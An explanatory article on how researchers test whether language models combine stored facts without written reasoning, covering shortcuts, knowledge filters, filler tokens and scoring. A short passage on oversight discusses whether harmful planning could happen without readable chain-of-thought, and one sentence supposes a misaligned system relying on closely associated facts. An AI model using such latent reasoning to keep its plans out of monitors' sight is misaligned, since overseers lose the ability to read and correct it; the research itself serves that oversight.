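# Testing whether language models combine facts without written reasoning, and how the test sets are filtered

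## What is implicit multi-hop reasoning, and why does a right answer not prove it?

In implicit multi-hop reasoning, a language model recalls and combines two or more stored facts without writing any intermediate step before its answer. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training on a very large amount of text stores many facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A typical model can complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon", and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono". But it may not be able to join those two facts to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" directly. Each step from one entity to the next is called a hop. Many papers call this kind of reasoning latent rather than implicit.

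The example comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, who looked for the place inside a model where each hop happens. They write a single-hop fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and a second entity. A two-hop question joins two triplets that share an entity, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3):

- e1, the head entity, is the one the question names: Imagine.
- r1, the first relation, is "performer".
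- e2, the bridge entity, links the two facts, and the question leaves it unnamed: John Lennon.
- r2, the second relation, is "spouse".
- e3, the answer entity, is Yoko Ono.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat each relation as a function, so that r1(e1) = e2 and the whole question becomes r2(r1(e1)) = e3. This works only if each relation leads to a single entity, and they therefore keep facts whose object is the only one or the best known. (Lennon married twice, so the running example needs the second half of that condition.)

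The definition requires the facts to come from the model's own parameters. In multi-hop reading comprehension, an older task, the researcher supplies the facts in the prompt. The prompt might contain one passage about the song and another about Lennon's marriage, usually among irrelevant passages, and the model has to find and combine the two. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) classes the older task as open-book question answering and implicit multi-hop reasoning as closed-book.

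Models do much better when the prompt contains the facts they need to combine. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents. The models could not combine the pairs without written steps, but they could when both facts were in the prompt. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a lookup table for every hop. With the question and the tables repeated, the model correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and over 75% of four-hop ones. Without tables, every model in the study was at or near chance on four hops. As Greenblatt points out, the tables reduce the task to matching strings, so a good score is no evidence that a model can recall the facts and chain them unaided.

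### Five routes to "Yoko Ono"

Suppose a model is asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and answers "Yoko Ono". It could have reached that answer in at least five ways, and only one of them is implicit multi-hop reasoning. The others are shortcuts or written-out reasoning, and researchers need a separate criterion for each when they build a test set.

| Route | What happens in the example | Criterion that addresses it |
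|---|---|---|
| Combining two facts internally | "Imagine" leads to Lennon and Lennon to Ono, with neither step on the page | None: this is the ability under test |
| Recalling the composite fact | Some training text stated outright that Ono was the wife of Imagine's performer, and the model stored that as one fact | Co-occurrence filter: remove the question if e1 and e3 appear together in training text |
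| Associating e1 with e3 (subject-object shortcut) | "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear near each other so often that the title alone suggests the name | Co-occurrence filter, and an ablated prompt without r1: "The spouse of Imagine is" |
| Guessing a common answer (relation-object shortcut) | "Yoko Ono" is a likely reply to any question about a performer's spouse | Ablated prompt without e1: "The spouse of the performer is" |
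| Writing the steps | The model first writes that the performer is John Lennon | Demand an immediate answer and reject any reply that contains steps |

The two ablated prompts come from Biran and colleagues, who removed a question from a model's test set if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either one. Neither prompt contains enough information to identify Ono, so a model that names her anyway did not need the missing part.

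The second and third routes are easy to confuse. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, separate them with a question about bananas: which letter begins the word for their usual color? A model might store "first letter of the color's name" as a single attribute of bananas and look it up in one step. Or it might answer "y" because the words "banana", "color" and "letter" are statistically related to it, without looking up any attribute. The difference matters for filtering because removing "the performer of" from the song question exposes a loose association between song and person, which never depended on those words. The same test could easily miss a stored composite fact, since the shortened prompt no longer specifies that fact.

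In principle, the co-occurrence filter solves this problem by searching for documents that name both the song and Ono. Texts that state the composite fact normally name both, as do texts that build up a loose association. "Imagine" is only an illustration here, and would make a poor test item because it would almost certainly fail the filter. The filter is hard to apply in practice. Balesni and colleagues call filtering documents at the scale of a training corpus notoriously difficult, and they argue that this prevents strong conclusions about how much of the observed success is memorisation.

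A model may also use more than one route for the same question. Yang and colleagues expect a prediction to draw on several pathways at once, ranging from shallow matching of words that occur together to real two-step inference. Even the first route may be less simple than the notation suggests. In the banana question, Shalev and colleagues found signs that a model's middle layers represent several candidate bridges at once (yellow, brown, green) and that the second step works on all of them. For Imagine, the model would similarly represent several possible performers, with Lennon the strongest candidate by far.

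A correct answer is weak evidence of which route a model took. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) searched the internal states of Llama 3 (3B), a small model from Meta, for the intermediate result on questions it answered correctly. When the model had to give a word's antonym in Spanish, they could clearly decode the English antonym before the Spanish answer appeared. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director before the year appeared. Across tasks, the presence of the intermediate result correlated only weakly with accuracy (r² = 0.22). The model may still have represented the director in a form that their decoding method missed, so the film result does not prove that it skipped that step.

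### Wrong answers and the compositionality gap

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. If a model is asked who married the performer of "Imagine" and fails to answer Yoko Ono, it may not know who performed the song, may not know whom John Lennon married, or may know both facts but fail to combine them. Only the last is a failure of multi-hop reasoning. Researchers therefore apply a knowledge filter, in which they ask the model for each single-hop fact separately and keep only the questions for which it gets both right. In most of the literature, "knowing" a fact means only that the model answers the single-hop question correctly. The filter also helps somewhat in interpreting right answers, since a model that answers Ono but cannot name Lennon as the performer is unlikely to have reached the answer through him.

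Ofir Press and colleagues gave the remaining failures a name in 2022, the "compositionality gap". As a ratio it is

gap = (questions with both single-hop answers right and the two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (questions with both single-hop answers right).

They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. One of their datasets, Compositional Celebrities, asks for a fact about a celebrity's birthplace, such as the country's calling code. Shalev and colleagues, who reused 6,547 of its prompts, count 14 question types and only 117 bridge countries, meaning countries that link the celebrity to the answer. A later audit of the dataset gives evidence about how many of its answers a model could reach by association. Khandelwal and Pavlick summarise the main finding as the models consistently failing on compositions whose hops they could solve independently.

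*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions for each hop, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions, depending on the model and the phrasing. The typical error was to stop at the bridge, for instance by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. With only 20 chains, these rates are rough, and some of the correct answers may not come from combining facts. One chain runs from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, which a model would get right by association alone. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a worse result when the bridge is one of 100,000 individuals. For a group of people held back for testing, models could name a person's friend and give that friend's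 birthday, but still failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether larger models narrow the gap. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites Press and colleagues for the view that scale alone does not solve the problem. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that scale helps up to a point. On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but they saw no improvement between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. For OLMo 2, it fell from 74% to 49% between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Two of the four tasks, arithmetic and Spanish antonyms, do not involve facts like those in the Imagine example, so the percentages do not carry over directly to questions about named entities.

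Newer models do better. Greenblatt built two-hop questions designed to be hard to guess or memorise, such as which element has the atomic number equal to a person's age at death. Without written steps, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of them correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 60%. The last two scores were measured with filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300 that adds no information but gives the model more computation before it answers. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. Missing knowledge probably explains few of the errors, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right. It seems safe to say that the early failures were not a fixed limit of language models, but that the gap between single-hop and two-hop accuracy had not closed.

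Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is, because the gap uses only the knowledge filter. Suppose a model knows both facts in 600 of 1,000 questions and answers 450 of those 600 correctly. The gap is 150 ÷ 600, or 25%. If the model can also answer 150 of the questions it got right from an ablated prompt, removing them leaves 450 questions. The model gets 300 of these right, so the gap becomes 150 ÷ 450, or 33%. Later work therefore uses a measure called latent composability, which removes guessable and unusable questions first and then takes the share of right answers (here 300 ÷ 450, or 67%).

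### Why researchers study the question

Model editing is the most concrete reason the difference matters. An edit changes one stored fact inside a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Suppose an edit replaces John Lennon with Elton John as the performer of Imagine. If the model combines facts when it answers, it should now name David Furnish as the performer's spouse without another edit. If it stored "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono" as a single fact, or merely associates her with the song, it will still answer Yoko Ono. Yang and colleagues conclude that where models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, editing the base facts alone can never be enough. They add that a model able to connect its facts need not store every combination separately, so it could use its parameters more efficiently.

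Written reasoning also takes more computation, because a model has to generate every token of its chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer, in sequence. Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed two reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning on questions whose answers are a word or a number. The extra text narrowed the gap to 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that does not reason in writing first. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. A model that could reliably combine facts internally would avoid most of that extra computation.

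The last reason concerns oversight. People who supervise AI systems can read a chain of thought for signs of bad intent, but this protects them only if the model needs to write down the reasoning that matters. Balesni and colleagues used two-hop questions to test whether it does. If models struggled to combine even two facts without writing, that would be some evidence that the much longer reasoning behind a seriously harmful plan would also have to be written down. Their results made them cautious about this inference, because success on real facts may come from shortcuts, and failure on invented facts may come from the artificial way the models learned them. They suggest testing monitoring directly, by having one model monitor the reasoning that another writes while carrying out a task.

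Readers of Greenblatt's post also asked what dangerous act would require a model to connect facts that never appeared together in its training data. One reply grants that the information a misaligned system would need is probably much more closely associated than the unrelated hops of a test question. If so, such a system could rely on the associations that filters remove, and a low score on filtered questions would be less reassuring than it seems.

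## How is written reasoning kept out of the answer?

Most language models that people use are instruction-tuned, meaning developers have trained them further to respond to requests instead of just continuing a text. These models tend to explain their answers. If asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model is likely to write that the performer is John Lennon before it names Yoko Ono. Once it has written Lennon's name, it only has to recall one fact, who his spouse was.

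Instructing a model not to explain its answer helps, but the model can ignore the instruction. Some newer systems also generate reasoning that the user never sees, so a two-word reply may follow hundreds of hidden words. Even occasional written reasoning raises the score, because models do much better on these questions when they write the steps. For example, a model that answers 40% of questions correctly without steps and 95% with them would score 45.5% if it wrote out the steps in a tenth of its replies.

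### Prompts that leave little room for steps

Base models have had no instruction training and only continue text, so researchers rewrite the question as an incomplete sentence for the model to finish, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". This format needs no instructions or examples, so it adds little that could influence which name the model picks. However, the sentence can be completed correctly in many ways, and a model that writes "a Japanese artist" would probably be marked wrong.

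An instruction-tuned model can receive the same sentence with a blank at the end and an instruction to write only the missing words. The wording stays close to the base-model version, but the score then depends partly on how well the model follows instructions. Balesni and colleagues used ordinary questions and changed only the instruction. For example, they asked where the spouse of Russ, an invented character, was born. In one version the model had to answer step by step, and the target answer named Russ's spouse, Hay, before the city, Showing. In the other it had to answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer", and the target was the single word "Showing".

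Balesni and colleagues also trained the models to answer directly. Of their 693 sets of three linked entities, 450 appeared in training with the two-hop question answered both directly and with written reasoning. The other 243 appeared only as separate facts, and the two-hop questions about them formed the test. Training probably enforces the format better than a prompt can, but it also gives the model practice at the task. The researchers wanted this practice because they hoped it would teach the models a general way of joining facts. It would be a problem in a study of what an ordinary model can already do.

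A lighter version of the same control puts several example questions with bare answers before the test question, so that the model imitates them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used five examples. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt) used 20 for Google's Gemini models, because those models reasoned far more often when given fewer.

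Examples can influence the answer as well as its format. If every example about a spouse ends with the name of a famous woman, the model may be more likely to answer with one, which would help it guess "Yoko Ono". An example could also reveal a fact that a test question needs, so Brauer and colleagues removed the example facts from their test sets. When Greenblatt switched to a subset of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, as one would expect, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. The switch had also changed the worked examples, which Greenblatt thought was unlikely to explain the fall but could not rule out.

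A limit on the length of the reply applies even if the model ignores instructions. But a limit that allows the answer may also allow the bridge (here, Lennon), since "Lennon: Yoko Ono" is barely longer than "Yoko Ono". A very tight limit cuts off long answers, such as the state mottos in Greenblatt's questions. Where the answer is a number, researchers can do better by asking for only the number and ending the prompt with "Answer:", as Brauer and colleagues did.

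### Models that reason out of sight

A reasoning model normally writes a chain of thought before its reply, and the company that runs the model may hide it. The simplest control is to turn reasoning off, but Gemini 3 Pro didn't have that option. Greenblatt instead wrote the opening of the model's reply for it, which is called prefilling, and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. He sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The unusual format might have lowered the model's accuracy. There is also a small chance that OpenRouter sometimes failed to return reasoning that had taken place, which would make the reported accuracy too high.

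A researcher running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can see every token. Brauer and colleagues tested one such model, Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi K2.5, by prefilling the markers that open and close its reasoning with nothing between them, and the model went straight on to its answer. This gives much better assurance that the model wrote no steps first. But a model trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when it can't, so its score may not reflect what a model trained to answer directly could do.

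### Checking what the model wrote

Because these controls sometimes fail, researchers also inspect the replies. Sohee Yang and colleagues did so for SOCRATES, their 2025 test set for measuring implicit multi-hop reasoning without shortcuts. They treat a correct answer as unusable if the bridge entity appears, under any of its listed names, before the answer entity, or if the model lists several candidate answers.

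For the question about "Imagine", the rule works like this:

- "Yoko Ono, who married John Lennon in 1969" is usable. A model generates text from left to right, so Lennon's name came too late to help it find the answer.
- "John Lennon performed it, and his wife was Yoko Ono" is unusable, because the model wrote the bridge first.
- "Yoko Ono or Cynthia Powell" is unusable too. Both women married Lennon, and the reply does not commit to either.

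The check looks only for the names on its list. It would catch "Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono" but could miss "the former Beatle's wife, Yoko Ono", even though the description helps the model nearly as much as the name would. A careless text search can also reject a direct answer. If the bridge is Mexico and the question is about its capital, the search will find "Mexico" in "Mexico City".

Studies differ in how they score replies that contain written reasoning. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 40 right directly, 10 right after writing the bridge, and 50 wrong. If the researcher drops the 10 replies with reasoning, the score is 40 out of 90, or 44%. If the researcher counts them as wrong, as Greenblatt does, the score is 40%. Dropping them also biases the remaining set of questions, because only correct answers are removed.

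### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler between the question and the answer, such as Greenblatt's count from 1 to 300 or a row of dots, can help because it gives the model extra positions at which to compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called a hidden state. Later tokens, such as those in the answer, can draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, such as the filler, through a mechanism called attention.

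Filler dots give the model more computation, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. When a model writes "John Lennon", the name becomes new input and passes through every layer again. Fixed dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer, and the second hop still has to happen in a later layer than the first.

Early results suggested that models could hardly use filler tokens. According to Brauer and colleagues, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with periods in commercial models in 2023 and saw no benefit. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that transformers could use dots to solve two hard algorithmic problems that they could not solve when answering immediately, but learning to do so was difficult. By 2026, Greenblatt was finding large gains in models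 that nobody had trained to use filler tokens.

Brauer and colleagues then tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models with no special training in written reasoning. The researchers put dots, a count (1 2 3 4 5) or the alphabet between the question and the answer.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a number to one fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
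| Adding two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Finding a letter (two hops) | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solving equations | Values defined in the prompt, with nothing to recall | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% (easier version) |

Only the letter task resembles the "Imagine" question in requiring the model to find an unnamed entity and then use it. The largest gain came on equations, which require no stored facts, so the benefit of filler is not specific to recall. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, scrambled sequences did worse, and filler placed before the question had no effect. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained slightly on letters (43% to 47%) but not on addition. Filler raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy on adding two facts from 39% to 48%, with its reasoning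 block left empty. When told to write the filler itself, Kimi K2.5 did so in 71% of attempts, and its accuracy on equations rose in those cases too.

The dots might have helped only by changing the format, so the researchers looked at what the models computed at the dots. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into the words the model would be most likely to produce from it. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number was readable at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it got the sum wrong, the two numbers were usually readable but the sum was not.

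They also copied the hidden computation at the dots from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore affect the result, but the model does not rely on them alone. Another program recovered the intermediate values from the dots in 82% to 94% of correctly answered examples, using a second language model to interpret a list of 50 candidate words. All the tasks had intermediate values that a word or number can name, so it is unclear whether the method would work for something like a hidden goal.

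Repeating the question can help about as much as filler. Greenblatt tested this on questions that add two facts, such as a person's age at death and an element's atomic number. With no worked examples, giving Claude Opus 4.5 five copies of the question raised its accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7%. Greenblatt does not know why repeats can substitute for worked examples. Part of the benefit probably comes from the model having already read the whole question when it processes the second copy. In the first copy of "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", it processes "spouse" and "performer" before it reaches the title.

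Long answers can have a similar effect. A model that replies "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono" restates the question before answering it. The reply passes the SOCRATES check because it does not include Lennon's name, but the model had more computation before giving the answer than one that wrote only "Yoko Ono".

### Models built to reason without visible words

Some researchers change the model so that it can take several steps without writing them out. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) call this latent chain of thought. They distinguish it from implicit (or latent) reasoning, where an ordinary model works within its fixed stack of layers.

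They studied CODI, a method that trains one model in two roles. As teacher, it writes out its steps. As student, it produces a fixed number of "thoughts" before its answer, each of them a list of numbers instead of a word, and learns to match the teacher's hidden states just before the answer. The test was arithmetic in which each value depends on the one before:

s₁ = x₁, and sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50.

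With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the bridge, or intermediate value, is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16. In a small three-layer model, the bridge was readable throughout the six thoughts. When the researchers stopped the answer position from drawing on the thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. But with four or more hops, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable, so even a model built for this purpose may not work through every step in turn.

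*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to ordinary written reasoning. The model generates short thoughts in plain language while it is still reading the question. It compresses each thought into numbers, which it adds to the tokens that follow, so the words never enter the visible text. On one two-hop test it scored 54.9%, about the same as a version that wrote its steps openly (54.8%) and far above one trained to answer immediately (33.5%). A reader who saw only the question and the answer could easily take this for implicit reasoning.

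### What counts as no written reasoning

Judged by whether the model writes out an intermediate step, the cases sort as follows.

| Case | Does the model put the bridge into words before answering? | Counts as no written reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | No | Yes |
| Fixed filler or repeated question | No | Yes, but the score needs its own label |
| Long answer without the bridge | No | Yes, with the same caution |
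| Hidden chain of thought | Usually, out of sight | No |
| Continuous thoughts, as in CODI | No, but it passes computed results forward as numbers | Yes in a literal sense, but it is a different ability from an ordinary model's |
| Plain-language thoughts while reading | Yes, out of sight | No |

How filler is labelled matters because it can raise scores substantially. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4's score from 17% to 31% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18% to 34% on the three-hop ones. Greenblatt's comparison across models uses each model's best score with filler, five repeats, or neither. That is reasonable for measuring how much a model can do without readable steps, which someone monitoring its text needs to know. But these scores are a poor comparison for a study that allowed only immediate answers.

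Some of the apparent gain from filler may also come from fewer invalid replies. Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number is the mathematician Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead). Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. But on a larger set of similar questions, it very often gave invalid replies without filler. If those count as wrong, the difference overstates how much the extra computation helped.

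## How do researchers check that the model knows each fact?

Even when a model answers without written steps, researchers can't tell from its score alone whether its wrong answers come from not knowing the facts or from failing to combine them. Suppose it gets 30% of a set of two-hop questions right. It might know both facts in every question but usually fail to combine them, or it might know both in only 30% of the questions and combine them every time. Researchers distinguish these cases with a knowledge filter, which removes any question if the model gets either fact wrong when asked about it separately.

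### Latent composability

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, base their main score on the questions that pass this filter. They also leave out unusable questions and guessable ones, meaning those that the model also gets right from an ablated prompt. The score is

latent composability = (remaining questions with the two-hop answer right) ÷ (all remaining questions).

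Ten invented questions show how this works.

| Questions | First fact | Second fact | Two-hop answer | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Right | Right | Right | Success |
| 3, 4, 5 | Right | Right | Wrong | Failure |
| 6 | Right | Right | Right, but also right without the head entity | Leave out: guessable |
| 7 | Right | Right | Right, after writing the bridge | Leave out: unusable |
| 8, 9 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Leave out: fact unknown |
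| 10 | Wrong | Right | Right | Leave out: fact unknown |

The model answers five of the ten two-hop questions correctly, so its raw accuracy is 50%. Only questions 1 to 5 remain after the exclusions. The model answers two of those correctly, so its latent composability is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

On any fixed set of questions, latent composability and the compositionality gap add up to 100%, but the two figures usually come from different sets. Here the gap also counts questions 6 and 7, so it is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. On questions 1 to 5 alone, it would be 60%.

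A published gap may use a different denominator from the one in its definition. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap as a proportion of examples, which would give 3 ÷ 10 in the table, but they calculate their reported percentages by dividing by the number of questions whose hops the model knows. Their filter is also stricter on questions that a model could solve in either order. For example, a model could find the Spanish antonym of an English word by translating the word first and then finding its antonym, so they also require the model to get those two steps right.

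Some studies check only one of the facts. To compare a model's internal states when it succeeds and when it fails, Biran and colleagues checked both facts for the failures but only the first for the successes. This is adequate for choosing examples to inspect, but not for calculating a success rate, because the researchers used different checks for the two groups and limited the size of each.

### The procedure in SOCRATES

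Yang and colleagues took the facts for SOCRATES from Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as triplets and lists alternative names for each entity. A test case consists of two single-hop questions, the two-hop question that joins them, and a list of accepted names for each of the three entities. One of their examples concerns a university in Cambodia:

- First fact: the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based (Cambodia).
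- Second fact: the name of the national anthem of Cambodia ("Nokor Reach").
- Two-hop question: the name of the national anthem of the country where that university is based.

Qwen 2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, got all three right.

The researchers wrote four templates by hand for each relation, giving 16 possible wordings for each type of two-hop question, and sampled one wording per test case. The two-hop question reuses the phrases from the single-hop questions, so if a model understood "is based" in the single-hop question, misreading the relation is unlikely to be why it fails the two-hop question.

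To score a reply, researchers first normalise it by putting it in lower case, removing accents and articles, and replacing punctuation with spaces. They then count it as correct if it contains any accepted name as a whole word or phrase. They call this exact match, although the name can appear anywhere in the reply. Base models need this leniency because they tend to keep writing after they have answered.

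SOCRATES leaves out relations that often have several valid answers, such as a person's children, and individual facts with more than one answer. If a performer had three children, a model might name one child in the single-hop question and use another as the bridge, reaching a different final answer without making a mistake. SOCRATES also leaves out relations that change over time, because the models' training data ends at different dates. This excludes questions about spouses, such as the one about "Imagine".

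Two further rules remove facts that the models probably had little chance to learn. The first discards a case when every open-source model in the study fails a single-hop question, because Yang and colleagues found that in such cases either the list of accepted names was faulty or the fact was obscure. This rule takes little effort and catches bad lists, but it also removes valid facts that only proprietary models such as GPT-4o knew. The second rule requires the two entities in each fact to appear together at least once in Dolma v1.5, an open training corpus of about 4.4 billion documents.

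### Where the check goes wrong

A model can guess a single-hop answer. If it answers "John Lennon" only because he is famous, the performer of "Imagine" still counts as a known fact. The model may then guess someone else in the two-hop question, which will be counted as a failure to combine facts. Suppose 100 questions pass the filter, but in 20 of them one answer was a lucky guess that the model doesn't repeat. If it gets 60 of the other 80 right, its latent composability should be 75%, but the measured score is 60%. To reduce this risk for countries in SOCRATES, the researchers asked two other models to guess the country from the name of the person or university, and dropped the question if either succeeded.

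The opposite error is to miss a fact that the model knows, because the question was worded badly for it. That question then drops out, which makes the sample smaller but does not directly add a false failure. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer some reassurance about wording. They asked 13 models about facts from Wikipedia in two phrasings, one close to the source text and one more natural, and found no significant difference. However, they compared overall distributions of scores, so individual facts could still pass in one phrasing and fail in the other if the changes roughly cancelled out.

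Lists of accepted names can be too short or too generous. The only accepted name for Cambodia's anthem is "Nokor Reach", so the test marks a model wrong if it gives the title in English. The test drops the case if the model does this in both the second single-hop question and the two-hop question, but records a false failure if it does so only in the two-hop question. Generous lists cause false passes. For example, Wikidata's names for the golfer Jack Nicklaus include "Bear", which would match any reply containing that word. Discarding facts that no open model answers correctly helps to find lists that are too short, but not generous ones, because those make a question easier to pass.

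Searching the whole reply for an accepted name has a similar weakness. If the answer is John Lennon, "Paul McCartney, who wrote songs with John Lennon" would pass. Calderon and colleagues avoid lists of accepted names by having a language model grade each reply against the correct answer. They don't score replies that the grader labels partly correct or impossible to judge. Graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 98.2% of the time, though two graders can share the same mistake.

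Models also recall some facts in only one direction, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse. A model might name Yoko Ono when asked for John Lennon's wife but fail to name Lennon when asked for Ono's husband. When Calderon and colleagues tested facts that GPT-5 had stored, it recalled 82.9% in the order of the source text and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse order was no harder for most of the models, which suggests that they had stored the connection but could not always produce the answer. A two-hop test therefore needs to check each fact in the direction that the question uses. A model that knows Lennon's wife could wrongly be rejected if the check asks for Ono's husband, and requiring both directions would discard usable questions.

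### How strict should "knowing" be?

SOCRATES gives a model one chance at each fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used many more. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took the model's greedy answer, which it builds by choosing the likeliest token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, where chance plays a part. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

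- HighlyKnown (24% of facts): every greedy answer was right.
- MaybeKnown (23%): some greedy answers were right.
- WeaklyKnown (17%): no greedy answer was right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- Unknown (36%): no answer was right.

The model knew 24% of the facts by the strictest standard and 64% by the loosest. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies the same scheme with 20 prompts and reports a similar gap, from 47% to 84%, but only for relations where more than 30% of the facts met the strictest standard.

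The choice of rule matters most for facts that a model gets right only some of the time. It might name the right performer for one song in seven of ten attempts, and for another song in only one of ten.

| Rule for calling a fact known | Seven right out of ten | One right out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which must be right | Known with 70% probability | Known with 10% probability |
| Every attempt right | Unknown | Unknown |
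| More than half right | Known | Unknown |
| At least one right | Known | Known |

A loose rule for counting facts as known will probably lower latent composability, because it lets in facts that the model recalls only occasionally. After further training on a typical mix of questions, the model that Gekhman and colleagues studied answered 98% of new HighlyKnown questions correctly, but only 68% of MaybeKnown and 14% of WeaklyKnown ones. If both facts in a two-hop question were MaybeKnown, and the model recalled each independently 68% of the time, it would get only about 46% of such questions right (0.68 × 0.68), even if it combined facts perfectly. The test would count the rest as failures to combine facts, although unreliable recall caused them.

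A strict rule makes failures easier to interpret, but it leaves fewer questions, mostly about well-known facts. Requiring more than half of the answers to be right, over several wordings, seems a reasonable compromise, but it takes many answers per fact. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170. At that rate, checking both facts in all 7,232 SOCRATES questions would take about 2.5 million answers per model, compared with about 14,500 when each fact gets one attempt.

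Researchers can also use a confidence threshold, which takes less computation than sampling. In a method called P(True), they show the model the correct answer and measure the probability it assigns to that answer being true. They count the fact as known if this probability is high enough. In a preliminary comparison by Gekhman and colleagues, P(True) worked less well than sampling. When both methods labelled the same share of facts unknown, the model later correctly answered questions about far more of the facts labelled unknown by P(True) than of those labelled unknown by sampling, so P(True) had probably missed more facts the model knew.

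Any of these rules would count some facts as unknown even though the model has stored them. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases where a model ranks the right answer above every wrong one but never produces it in 1,000 attempts. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the right answer is often among its most likely candidates. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for such facts by supplying the first token of the answer and seeing whether the model can finish it. It also supplies wrong first tokens that are about equally likely, to check that the model doesn't accept any first token it is given.

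Calderon and colleagues measured how common the problem is. They gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model could complete it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them. (The recall test was demanding, with two phrasings in each direction.)

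It seems right for a test of implicit reasoning to leave out facts that the model has stored but can't recall, since the model can't combine them. For the same reason, researchers should not let the model reason during the single-hop check. In the leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested, 10% to 20% of facts were accessible only after reasoning. If these facts passed the check, a model that had to answer the two-hop question immediately would often fail because it could not recall one of them.

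### Comparing models

Models know different facts, so their latent composability scores are usually based on different questions. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o answered 438 qualifying questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 434, but Claude scored higher, at 8.4% against 7.6%. This implies that about 5,800 questions qualified for GPT-4o and about 5,200 for Claude. GPT-4o may be slightly worse at combining facts, or its extra questions may have been harder.

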